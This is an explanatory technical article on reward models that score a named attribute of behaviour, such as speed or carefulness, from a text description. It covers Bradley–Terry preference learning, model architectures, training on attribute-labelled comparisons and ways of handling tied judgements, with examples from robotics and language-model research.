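# Reward models that score a named attribute of behaviour from its description in words

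## What it means to score one attribute at a time

A reward model is a learned function that gives a piece of behaviour a numerical score. Engineers use reward models when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, such as when a robot tidies a table or a chatbot explains something clearly. Most reward models return one score for overall quality. A language-conditioned reward model also takes a description of one attribute in words, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and returns a score for how strongly the behaviour shows that attribute. The same robot run can score high for speed and low for carefulness. The main open question is whether the scores stay valid for attributes and wordings absent from training.

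The reward model scores the behaviour of a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks a system's next action from what the system has observed so far. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the record of what happened. This is a sequence of states or camera images for a robot, sometimes with the actions as well, and a response or a whole conversation for a language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its trajectories receive more reward. A video game's points counter can serve as the reward, but tidying a table has no such counter, so a reward model has to supply the number.

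### Scores from comparisons

People find it hard to give behaviour a consistent mark out of ten. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead gave contractors the easier task of choosing the better of two clips of a simulated robot or a video game. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and a typical answer took three to five seconds. One neural network learned a reward function from the answers while a second, the policy, trained on the rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

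To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If trajectory A has a score of 1.2 and trajectory B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1.0, and the model predicts that a judge will pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.0)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Training starts from known choices and unknown scores, and adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the choices as well as they can. For a trajectory with many steps, the score is usually the sum of the rewards for each step.

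The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards before training on them. A speed score of 1.2 has meaning only relative to another trajectory's speed score, and comparisons of speed don't determine how large a speed score should be next to a carefulness score. The formula also implies that the chance of human error approaches zero as the difference grows, but people sometimes misjudge obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the Bradley–Terry form as a useful approximation of human preferences, which seems right.

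### Why one overall label is ambiguous

Suppose a robot arm puts glasses away in a cupboard twice. In the first run, it takes ten seconds and knocks two glasses together. In the second, it takes forty seconds and knocks none. Asked which run is better, someone in a hurry may pick the fast one, and the owner of the glasses will probably pick the slow one. If the judges split evenly, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives both runs the same score, as it would if nobody could tell them apart. If 65 of 100 judges pick the slow run, the best-fitting score difference is ln(65/35), or about 0.62, which depends as much on who judged as on what the robot did.

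If we ask two narrower questions instead, nearly everyone will agree that the first run was faster and that the second was more careful. The two runs and the two descriptions, "faster" and "more careful", form a preference-reversal pair, in which the behaviour stays the same but the preferred run changes with the description.

The same problem affects judgements of text. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates as low as about 65% between people asked which of two responses is better. It explains this with the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, meant to hold in all circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which further information could overturn. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. An annotator who doesn't know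 has to guess, and the reward model is then trained on that judgement with no record that it was a guess.

Pitis and colleagues also give a bound that separates two sources of error. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two responses and $\hat\Delta$ the model's estimate of it. Let $c$ be the criterion that the user has in mind and $\hat c$ the criterion that the model assumes. Then

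$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The term $|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c|$ is the error the model makes when it scores by the correct criterion. The term $|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$ is the error from assuming the wrong criterion. This second term drops to zero when the user states the criterion unambiguously, leaving only the error in scoring the stated attribute. A stated criterion can still be ambiguous. For example, "careful" can mean slow, precise, or unlikely to break anything.

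### Three ways to keep attributes apart

The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each attribute. Developers collect comparisons for speed and train a speed model, then do the same for carefulness. Each new attribute requires new labelling and training, and nothing the speed model has learned about robot motion carries over.

Another arrangement, which takes fewer resources, is one model with a fixed set of outputs. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback on simulated agents, annotators compare two segments of behaviour once for each attribute, and a single model maps a segment to a list of $k$ strengths, each between 0 and 1. Reward models for text often have the same structure. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a shared network that turns a question and a response into a vector, and a set of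 small output layers, or heads, that each compute one attribute's score from that vector. Some of these models learn from ratings instead of comparisons. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) describes training on ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, then combining the separate scores into one reward with a weighted sum.

A reward model that gives each attribute its own score may not measure each one separately. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test set for reward models, examined an Nvidia model that gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. In some domains, the correctness scores of good and bad responses largely overlapped.

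The remaining arrangement is to make the attribute an input. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) trained models to score properties such as the step size and softness of movement of a simulated walking robot. Their scoring function takes the robot's state joined to a code for the attribute. In one version the code is a position in a list, so the function can score only the attributes on that list. In the other it is a sentence embedding, a vector that a pretrained language encoder computes from a phrase. This version could accept a phrase from outside the list, but Guan and colleagues used embeddings only as a substitute for list positions and left using the embeddings' meaning to later work.

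For text, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, define the task as a function $S(P, Q, X)$ that returns a number for a principle $P$, a prompt $Q$ and a response $X$. They want one model to reward the same two answers differently in different settings without retraining, because a customer service chatbot may need brevity where a research assistant needs detail.

Only a model that takes the description as an input can accept an attribute that nobody has labelled. If a user asks for "sneakiness", such a language-conditioned model returns a number straight away, while a collection of separate models or a model with a fixed set of outputs has no score for it. But a language-conditioned model would also return a number for a string of nonsense, so getting a score is no evidence that the score is right. This design also makes it practical to train on a great many descriptions at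 once. The data behind *RLBFF* (2025), a method for training text reward models on short principles, contains 1,414 different principles, including "clarity of guidance", and few developers would want to maintain a separate model for each.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of steering a reward model with language goes back at least to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written largely at DeepMind. They suggested conditioning the reward function on natural language instructions, because people want agents to pursue many goals in the same environment and want to state those goals in ordinary words.

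Leike and colleagues also hoped for better generalisation. Machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs that resemble their training data, which they regarded as a serious problem for reward models because a policy in training keeps producing behaviour that is new to the reward model. They conjectured that if the training data covered the space of natural language paragraphs densely enough, unfamiliar inputs "might" become very rare, but they reported no experiment to test this.

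The conjecture has a gap when applied to attributes. A language-conditioned reward model takes a description and a trajectory as input, and training data can cover descriptions densely without covering the pairs densely. For example, the word "gently" may appear in thousands of training sentences even though no labelled example shows what gentle motion looks like on a particular robot arm.

A data set can also cover some kinds of phrase much better than others. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) counted the kinds of phrase in about 280,000 annotation sentences from a robot data set. Around 40% of the sentences contained a word for the direction of motion, such as "left" or "lift". Only about 0.014% contained a phrase that places a motion relative to the robot, such as "away from the robot".

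Leike and colleagues cited *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) for the idea of conditioning rewards on instructions. That system learned to judge whether an arrangement of coloured blocks in a small grid world satisfied an instruction such as "put a red circle above a blue square". The trained policy did as well on a held-out 10% of the 990 possible instructions as on the rest, but a simple grammar generates all 990, so a held-out instruction is in effect a new combination of familiar parts. More important for attributes, the reward model received single states and never a whole trajectory, so it could check that the circle was above the square but not whether the agent had got it there quickly or slowly.

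### Task and manner

In the instruction "open the drawer gently", "open the drawer" describes a task and "gently" describes a manner of doing it. A camera image of the open drawer often shows whether the robot did the task, but judging the manner usually requires seeing the motion. Guan and colleagues note that some attributes, such as step size, are visible at a single moment, while others, such as softness, only appear over many steps.

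Leike and colleagues describe reward modelling as separating the "What?" from the "How?", where the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy works out how. Their "how" refers to the means, which the user is content to leave to the machine. The term can mislead here because the manner of behaviour is also a "how", but one the user cares about, so it belongs in the reward.

Recent work on robots measures how a task was done as well as whether it was done. *RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, records separately whether an execution reached the goal and whether it followed the requested procedure. A robot that delivers the right object with the wrong arm passes on the goal and fails on the procedure. *Beyond Success* (2025) adds quality conditions to eight simulated tasks. In one, a ketchup bottle must be at the bottom of the basket and still in the gripper at the moment of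 release, which rules out dropping it in from above. These conditions are yes-or-no, whereas an attribute such as gentleness comes in degrees, so it suits a score learned from comparisons.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) observe in *TempoBridge* that the language given to instruction-following robots mostly specifies what the robot should achieve, while how it should move stays implicit in the demonstrations it learned from. A reward model that handles new task descriptions may therefore still fail on new descriptions of manner, so the two abilities need to be assessed separately. The distinction between task and manner is less clear for a language model. "Answer the question" is a task and "concisely" is a manner, but "give relevant examples" could be either.

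### Four tests of transfer

A claim that a reward model "generalises" can mean very different things. The table lists four tests, roughly from easiest to hardest, for an imaginary model trained on labelled comparisons of "speed" and "softness of movement" in a walking robot.

| Test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New trajectories | The behaviour only | "Speed", on walks that were not in training |
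| Rewording | The words for a known attribute | "Treads lightly" in place of "softness of movement" |
| Held-out attribute | The attribute itself, under any wording | "Step size" |
| New domain | The kind of behaviour, and perhaps the attribute too | "Softness of movement", for an arm lifting a box |

Any useful reward model must at least succeed on new trajectories. This success is not evidence that the model uses language, since a model with one fixed output per attribute can also achieve it.

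*One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, requires a robot's decision to stay the same when a new phrasing keeps the task and to change when the phrasing alters the task. A reward model needs both checks too, because a model that ignored its description would be perfectly stable under rewording but useless. The title of *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) suggests that stability can't be taken for granted either.

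It is easy to mistake an attribute for a held-out one when only its wording is new. The principles in *RLBFF* include "avoidance of repetition", and the human labels behind its test set include "contains repetitions". A model that has learned to score one can score the other by reversing the sign. A subtler problem is that a model can appear to score a new attribute when it is scoring a correlated one. A robot that walks faster often takes longer steps, so a model that repeated its speed score when asked for step size would put many pairs in the right order. A convincing test has to include pairs whose order on the new attribute differs from their order on the familiar ones.

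Putting a new domain at the bottom of the table is a rule of thumb. Scoring speed on an unfamiliar robot could well be easier than scoring an unfamiliar attribute on a familiar one, and the hardest case is when both are unfamiliar. Guan and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the robot's body would not differ much from those in the training data.

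## How a description and a trajectory become one number

Language-conditioned reward models differ mainly in where the description enters the calculation. If it enters early, the words can affect how the model processes the behaviour. Adding it later usually takes less compute, but the words can then only select from the information the model has already extracted from the behaviour.

### Why the two inputs must interact

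Suppose a model computes one number $a(\tau)$ from the trajectory $\tau$ and another number $b(l)$ from the description $l$, then adds them:

$$r(\tau, l) = a(\tau) + b(l)$$

The score changes whenever the description changes, so the model appears to use language. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, and both trajectories in a comparison come with the same description:

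$$r(\tau_A, l) - r(\tau_B, l) = [a(\tau_A) + b(l)] - [a(\tau_B) + b(l)] = a(\tau_A) - a(\tau_B)$$

The term $b(l)$ cancels, so the model ranks trajectories in the same order for every attribute. On every preference-reversal pair, it therefore predicts the wrong choice for at least one description. More labels can't fix this, because $b(l)$ doesn't affect the predicted choices and so receives no training signal. For the robot that put glasses away twice, equal numbers of "faster" and "more careful" labels would push both runs towards the same score, just as evenly split overall judgements did.

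Multiplying the two inputs avoids the problem. Let each run be a vector of its speed and carefulness, with (2, −1) for the fast run and (−1, 2) for the slow run. Let "faster" be (1, 0) and "more careful" be (0, 1). The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, gives the fast run 2 and the slow run −1 under "faster". Under "more careful" the two scores swap, so the slow run ranks higher.

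An engineer can easily build an additive model by accident. Joining a trajectory vector $x$ and a description vector $y$ end to end and applying a single linear layer gives $w_x \cdot x + w_y \cdot y$, which has the form that cancels. A nonlinear step between two linear layers solves this. The usual choice is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In max(0, $x + y$), for example, a very negative $y$ makes the output zero whatever $x$ is, so the description can determine which features of the trajectory affect the score.

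When the score is a sum over steps and each step contributes $a(s_t) + b(l)$, the description adds $T \cdot b(l)$ to the score of a trajectory of $T$ steps. The difference between two trajectories' scores then contains $(T_A - T_B) \cdot b(l)$, so the description can only favour shorter or longer trajectories. Such a model could appear to score "speed" correctly, because a robot that finishes a task faster takes fewer steps. A test with clips of equal length would reveal the flaw.

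### A description joined to every state

The scoring function in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, the 2022 system for simulated robots, meets this requirement with a small nonlinear network. At each step, Guan and colleagues join the robot's state to the attribute's code $e_\alpha$, which is either an index code (its position in a list) or a sentence embedding of 768 numbers, and pass the result through a three-layer network $f$. The outputs for all the steps add up to the attribute's strength in the trajectory:

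$$\zeta(\tau, \alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f([s, e_\alpha])$$

Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of clips, with a label for which clip shows the attribute more, which is not necessarily the better one. Because $f$ receives one state at a time, that state has to include anything that unfolds over several steps. Guan and colleagues stacked five consecutive raw states into one to capture unsteady movement of a robot arm.

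Users rarely want an attribute at its maximum. For example, someone may want a household robot to take long steps and walk fairly softly, but not as softly as it can. Guan and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a reward function that takes the robot's state and a list of target strengths, such as −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size. It should give the most reward to trajectories whose strengths are closest to the targets.

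The second model needs no further human labels. The training procedure draws three clips at random and uses the estimator's scores for one of them as the target. It marks whichever of the other two has scores closer to the target as preferred, and skips the pair if they are about equally close. A user can then find the desired behaviour by binary search. The system shows behaviour from the middle of an attribute's range, the user asks for more or less of the attribute, and the system halves the range.

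The list of targets grows with the number of attributes, so developers must fix the attributes in advance. A variant avoids this by editing an existing trajectory, called the anchor. Its reward function takes the anchor, one attribute and a direction, "more" or "less". It favours trajectories that differ from the anchor by the smallest noticeable change in that attribute and otherwise match it. The training data are harder to collect because developers must find pairs of clips that differ by one small step. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as small can be subjective.

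They tested both versions on nine attributes in four simulated domains:

- a two-legged walker (step size and softness of movement)
- an arm lifting objects (speed and instability)
- a car changing lanes (sharpness of steering and distance to the following vehicle)
- a snake (width of its bends, compression and speed)

About 200 labelled clips were enough for the estimator to learn two attributes together. The clips were synthetic, and their labels came from formulas rather than human judgement. The formula for softness used how fast the feet moved and landed. Human labels would be less consistent, so learning from them may take more than 200 clips.

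For each domain, Guan and colleagues drew 20 target behaviours that were absent from the data set. A trial succeeded if the system came close enough to the target within 500 rounds of feedback. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten levels. The comparison method was ordinary preference learning, in which the user only chooses between pairs of clips. The table gives their reported success rates, with the average number of rounds in successful trials in brackets.

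| Method | Lane change | Arm | Snake | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target strengths, index code | 95% (3.95) | 100% (2.8) | 85% (4.17) | 100% (3.75) |
| Target strengths, sentence embedding | 100% (3.05) | 100% (2.5) | 80% (6.38) | 95% (3.78) |
| Anchor editing, index code | 70% (7.07) | 70% (12.23) | 55% (6.45) | 95% (5.47) |
| Anchor editing, sentence embedding | 90% (5.78) | 80% (10.75) | 60% (4.17) | 90% (5.16) |
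| Ordinary preference learning | 100% (162.3) | 60% (159.5) | 5% (not given) | 100% (84.6) |

The attribute methods greatly reduce the feedback needed, but they start with about 200 labelled clips that ordinary preference learning doesn't need. A developer who wanted a single walking style might do less labelling with ordinary preference learning, which needed about 85 comparisons on the walker. The advantage of the attribute methods comes from reusing the same attribute model for many users and targets.

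Every method did worse when the tolerance was five to ten times stricter. The target-strength version with index codes fell to between 55% and 80%, and ordinary preference learning fell to between 5% and 35%.

Both attribute methods failed more often near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one walker trial, raising the target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 didn't produce a longer step, and the binary search got stuck. Guan and colleagues blame the second model, because the estimator's scores still tracked the true strength at the extremes. The estimator has to learn only one ordering per attribute, while the second model needs a different one for every possible set of targets. The anchor version sometimes reproduced its anchor, for example when the user asked a robot taking long steps to walk more softly.

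The 20 targets were unfamiliar configurations of attributes that all had training labels, so these results are evidence about new behaviour but not about new attributes. The sentence embeddings don't change that, because the network only had to tell apart the vectors for each domain's two or three attributes, and nothing in its training determined what it should return for the embedding of an unfamiliar phrase. The results also give little reason to think that the embeddings' meaning helped. Each trial is worth five percentage points, so most of the gaps between the two codes amount to one or two trials, and under the stricter tolerance the target-strength version did worse on the snake with embeddings (25%) than with the other code (55%).

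### Separate encoders for behaviour and text

Another approach summarises the whole trajectory in one vector and the description in another, and combines them only at the end. An early example is *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020), which scores how well a video of a simulated robot arm matches a task description such as "push the green button". One network encodes the video from three camera angles and a second encodes the words. The model joins the two vectors and passes them through two linear layers with a ReLU between them, so the inputs can interact.

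Goyal and colleagues trained the model on matching and mismatched pairs of videos and descriptions instead of comparisons. A complete matching video has a target score of 1, a complete mismatched one has −1, and partial videos fall in between. If the scene contained several objects, the mismatched description referred to a different object in the scene. Otherwise the network could have predicted the targets well just by detecting the named object, whether or not the robot was using it.

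They then added the scores to the hand-designed rewards for 16 scenes, and the average number of successful episodes in a training run rose from 79.4 to 126.9. The average was 133.5 when they retrained the reward model on only the last frame of each video, so scoring these tasks didn't depend on seeing the whole movement, as scoring the manner of a movement usually would. The test scenes and descriptions were new but came from the same 13 tasks as the training data, so the experiment tested the model on new trajectories and rewordings but not on new tasks.

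A simpler way to combine the vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely their directions agree. CLIP, a pretrained pair of encoders, is suited to this because its training pulls the vectors of images and their captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP as a reward model without any further training:

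$$R(s) = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \mathrm{CLIP}_I(s)}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\| \, \|\mathrm{CLIP}_I(s)\|}$$

$\mathrm{CLIP}_L$ encodes the description and $\mathrm{CLIP}_I$ encodes an image of the current state. Researchers used prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" to train a simulated humanoid on eight poses. One of them rated the videos, counting a trial as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. It reached 100% success on five poses, including kneeling and the splits, and 64% on standing with hands on hips. It failed completely at crossing its arms and standing on one leg.

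These results depended heavily on the model and on how the simulator was rendered. Only the largest of four CLIP models could teach kneeling, and the other three produced 0% success. With the largest model, the success rate was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera angle, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% with both more realistic colours and a better camera angle. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the arm poses failed because CLIP couldn't distinguish them from ordinary standing.

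A second prompt for the neutral state, "a humanoid robot", is meant to remove irrelevant information. The direction from its text vector to the vector for the kneeling prompt should capture what kneeling adds. Moving the image vector part of the way onto the line through the two text vectors makes the reward less sensitive to everything else in the picture. On the kneeling task, this brought the scores closer to human labels, especially for the smaller models.

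This method used no reward labels, so in one sense every description was new to it. But CLIP had been trained on a huge collection of captioned images, which probably included many people kneeling, so the method doesn't show that a model can score an unfamiliar concept. It also scores one image at a time, so it suits poses but not the manner of a movement. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest encoding video for goals that a single image can't show.

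Separate encoders can also learn from attribute labels. In Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, each training example contains two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase such as "move faster" that describes how B differs from A. With $\phi$ for the trajectory vectors and $\psi_l$ for the phrase vector, the main part of the loss is

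$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\psi_l \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If we define the score as $r(\tau, l) = \psi_l \cdot \phi(\tau)$, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss for preferring B to A under the description $l$. On two simulated robot arms, the dot product had the correct sign for 84.9% and 82.9% of test examples. Yang and colleagues wrote phrases for a set of hand-designed features, used GPT-3.5 to expand them to more than 600 sentences per arm, and reserved some sentences and trajectories for testing. The figures therefore cover rewordings and new trajectories, and give no evidence about held-out attributes.

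All three systems summarise the behaviour before the description has any effect. If the trajectory vector doesn't record how hard a plate hit the table, no description of gentleness can recover it. A system can score a new attribute only if the encoder happened to keep the relevant information, either from its pretraining or because some training attribute depended on it. Goyal and colleagues recognised this limitation and suggested that more complex domains might need a model that links particular words to particular parts of the video.

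### One transformer for both inputs

Most current vision-language models can make those links because they process words and images in a single transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are small pieces of text or image, and repeatedly updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. The word "gently" can therefore affect how the model processes the moment the plate lands.

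*Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robot tasks, starts from a pretrained vision-language model with about four billion parameters. Its input is the instruction and a sample of frames from the video, with a learned token after each frame. A small output network, ending in a linear layer, turns the vector at each of these tokens into a progress score, so one pass through the transformer scores every sampled frame. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar layout for attributes such as speed and carefulness, with a single linear layer whose outputs add up to the trajectory's score.

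In both models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of the inputs matters. Torne and colleagues put the question about the attribute before the images, so each frame's vectors can depend on the attribute. If the images came first, each frame's vectors would be the same for every description, as they are with separate encoders. But the description could still draw on detailed vectors from every frame, whereas a separate encoder often provides only a single summary.

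### The probability of a "yes"

A vision-language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and *TOPReward* (2026) uses these probabilities to score robot videos without any reward training. Its prompt contains the video and a statement that the robot completes a given task, followed by the question of whether the statement is true. The reward comes from the probability of the answer "True". Scoring longer and longer portions of the video, each from the start, gives a reward that can change as the robot makes progress.

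This avoids having the model write a number such as "7 out of 10", which would require it to use the scale consistently. The wording around the question still matters. For the open models in *TOPReward*, adding the standard chat formatting could reduce performance substantially.

The calculation is closer to a linear output than it looks. A language model computes a token's unnormalised log-probability by taking the dot product of its final vector $h$ with a weight vector for that token, sometimes with a constant added. Leaving out the constants, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are

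$$\log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

This is a linear output layer with pretrained weights. A developer can use it as is or train it further on comparisons.

The untrained version suits yes-or-no tasks better than attributes, which come in degrees. The probability that "the robot moved gently" is true measures how confident the model is that the word applies. Two runs could both get 0.99 even if one was much gentler than the other. Training on attribute-labelled comparisons pushes the model to score such runs differently.

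### Written reasoning before the score

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to score responses, often do this. The description can then affect both the reasoning and the final number.

That influence can also be harmful. *D&A* (2026), a method for scoring robot videos, addresses the concern that a model which knows the intended task tends to describe the video as if the robot were doing it. One component writes an account of the whole video without access to the instruction, and an assessor then works from this account. The separation isn't complete, because an earlier step uses the instruction and the video to list the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. The list keeps the account at the same level of detail as the instruction. For example, if the instruction distinguishes the left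 cup from the right one, the account should too.

Like a trajectory vector from a separate encoder, a written account can lose the detail that an attribute depends on. "The arm places the plate on the table" leaves out how hard the plate landed, so an assessor cannot score gentleness from it. If the model writing the account is told that gentleness matters, it can report how the plate landed, but it may also be more likely to call the landing gentle. I know of no design that fully removes this trade-off.

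### What each design costs

The computation needed depends on how much of the work a developer can reuse. A developer who scores 10,000 trajectories on 10 attributes needs 100,000 scores.

| Design | Main work | What the description can change |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding joined to each state | 10 text encodings, then a small network on every state for each attribute | How much each state adds to the total |
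| Separate encoders | 10,000 trajectory encodings, 10 text encodings and 100,000 cheap combinations | How the finished summary becomes a score |
| Transformer, description first | 100,000 full passes | How the model processes every frame |
| "Yes" token, video first | 10,000 passes over video if the model stores its intermediate results, then 100,000 short passes over text | What the answer takes from the frames |
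| Reasoning about each attribute | 100,000 written answers | What the model writes and the final score |
| Shared account, then assessment | 10,000 written accounts and 100,000 assessments of text | The assessment, but little of the account |

The advantage of separate encoders shrinks when a policy trains on a single attribute. The system encodes the description once but must still encode each new image the policy produces. Rocamonde and colleagues used four graphics processors for rendering and CLIP calculations, but only one for policy updates. Written reasoning usually takes the most computation during training, because a language model generates its answer one token at a time.

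Within the limits set by these designs, the training data determine which parts of a description affect the score. Goyal and colleagues measured how sensitive PixL2R's predictions were to each word. For "push the green button", the predictions were almost twice as sensitive to "green" and "button" as to "push". The button allowed only one action, so the model could identify the task without the verb. For the faucet, which the robot could turn on or off, "turn on" had as much effect as the noun.

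## Training on comparisons labelled by attribute

To train a language-conditioned reward model, developers show annotators two trajectories and ask which one shows a named attribute more. An annotator who has just watched both can answer for several attributes, so one pair often carries several labels. The loss adds up one Bradley–Terry term for each label:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_k^{+}, l_k) - r(\tau_k^{-}, l_k)\big)$$

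Here $l_k$ is the $k$-th description for the pair, $\tau_k^{+}$ is the trajectory the annotator picked under that description, $\tau_k^{-}$ is the other trajectory, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The number of labels, $K$, can differ from pair to pair. Ordinary preference learning uses the same formula with a single label per pair and no description.

### One pair with two labels

Take the robot that put glasses away twice, once fast with a knock and once slowly without one. The annotator picks the fast run for "speed" and the slow run for "carefulness". Suppose a partly trained model gives these scores:

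| Description | Fast run | Slow run | Annotator's pick | Probability the model gives the pick | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "speed" | 1.2 | 0.2 | Fast run | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| "carefulness" | 0.5 | 0.1 | Slow run | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The model ranks the two runs correctly for speed but incorrectly for carefulness. Training on each label moves that attribute's score difference in the right direction, with a gradient whose size is one minus the probability in the table. This is 0.27 for speed and 0.60 for carefulness, so training mostly corrects the carefulness scores. If those scores change to −0.7 for the fast run and 1.3 for the slow one, the carefulness loss falls from 0.91 to 0.13.

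When two runs have opposite labels for two attributes, a model with one overall score minimizes its total loss by scoring both runs equally, which gives 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that also takes the attribute's description as input can bring the total close to zero, so these pairs are especially useful for teaching the model to use the description.

The loss is a sum over labels, so an attribute with 1,000 labels has ten times the weight of one with 100. Developers who want rare attributes to count equally have to reweight the terms or collect more labels for those attributes.

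### Missing labels

If nobody judged a pair for "softness", the sum has no softness term for that pair. The softness scores of the two runs may still change, because all descriptions share one network, but the pair has no softness label to guide the change.

A missing label differs from a judgement that two runs are equal. The difference matters most when annotators choose the attributes themselves, since people tend to mention what stands out. An annotator is more likely to mention carefulness after watching a robot drop a plate than after watching two uneventful runs. The carefulness labels would then come mostly from pairs with an obvious difference, and the model would learn little about how to order two runs that are both fairly careful.

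### Ties

Annotators often can't see a difference, and many labelling tools let them record this. For *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), 100 crowdworkers compared three-second videos of simulated walking and hopping robots and chose "left side", "equal" or "right side" for each attribute. The reward model has a fixed output for each attribute and doesn't read descriptions, but its loss also treats each attribute separately. A tie counts as half a label for each side, so the loss for that pair is lowest when the two scores are equal.

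Much of the disagreement between annotators in this study came from ties. Three of them labelled the same 100 pairs for five attributes of a two-legged walker, and Dong and colleagues counted how often all three agreed.

| Attribute | All three agree | All three agree, leaving out "equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% |
| Preference for one leg | 79% | 97% |
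| Humanness | 72% | 86% |

People seldom disagreed about which walker was faster, but they did disagree about whether the difference was large enough to report. "Humanness", the most abstract of the five attributes, had the lowest agreement in both columns. It was also the only attribute for which extra labels clearly helped. When the number of training labels rose from 800 to 3,200, the model's accuracy rose from 79% to 88% for humanness but stayed at about 92% for speed.

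"Equal" can also mean different things for different attributes. Annotators were instructed to choose it for torso height when they couldn't tell which torso was higher, but for leg preference when the walker used both legs normally. Treating both as ties mixes uncertainty about a difference with an observation about the walker's gait.

Instead of splitting ties in half, a developer can treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a formula that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. With $d = r_A - r_B$,

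$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + \theta}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{d}}$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter $\theta$ is at least 1. At $\theta = 1$ ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At $\theta = 5$, two equally good items tie two-thirds of the time.

Liu and colleagues prove that if people's judgements follow this formula but the labelling tool forces them to choose, and they settle ties at random, then an ordinary Bradley–Terry model underestimates score differences. Suppose the true difference is 2 and $\theta$ is 5. People prefer A with probability 0.60, prefer B with probability 0.03, and see a tie with probability 0.38. The fitted difference then depends on how the developer handles the ties:

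| Treatment of ties | Fitted difference |
|---|---|
| Third outcome, with the correct $\theta$ | 2.00 |
| Forced choice, or half a label for each side | 1.30 |
| Dropped from the data | 3.12 |

Dropping ties exaggerates the difference here because it removes the judgements that showed the two items to be close. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares Rao and Kupper's model with Davidson's 1970 model. Under Davidson's model, however, dropping ties introduces no bias, because the ratio of wins for A to wins for B is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model whatever the tie rate.

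The evidence on whether this matters in practice is mixed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found more ties in votes on the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena when the chatbots were closely matched, so discarding ties made the chatbots look easier to tell apart than they are. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for training video generators, reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos clearly different scores, while a version with a tie outcome keeps their scores close. But in *RENEW* (2026), which uses comparisons to train models that predict what happens next in simple puzzles, neither dropping ties nor splitting them evenly between the two options was consistently better. Its labels came from a formula that declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error, so the result may not hold for ties from people who can't see a small difference.

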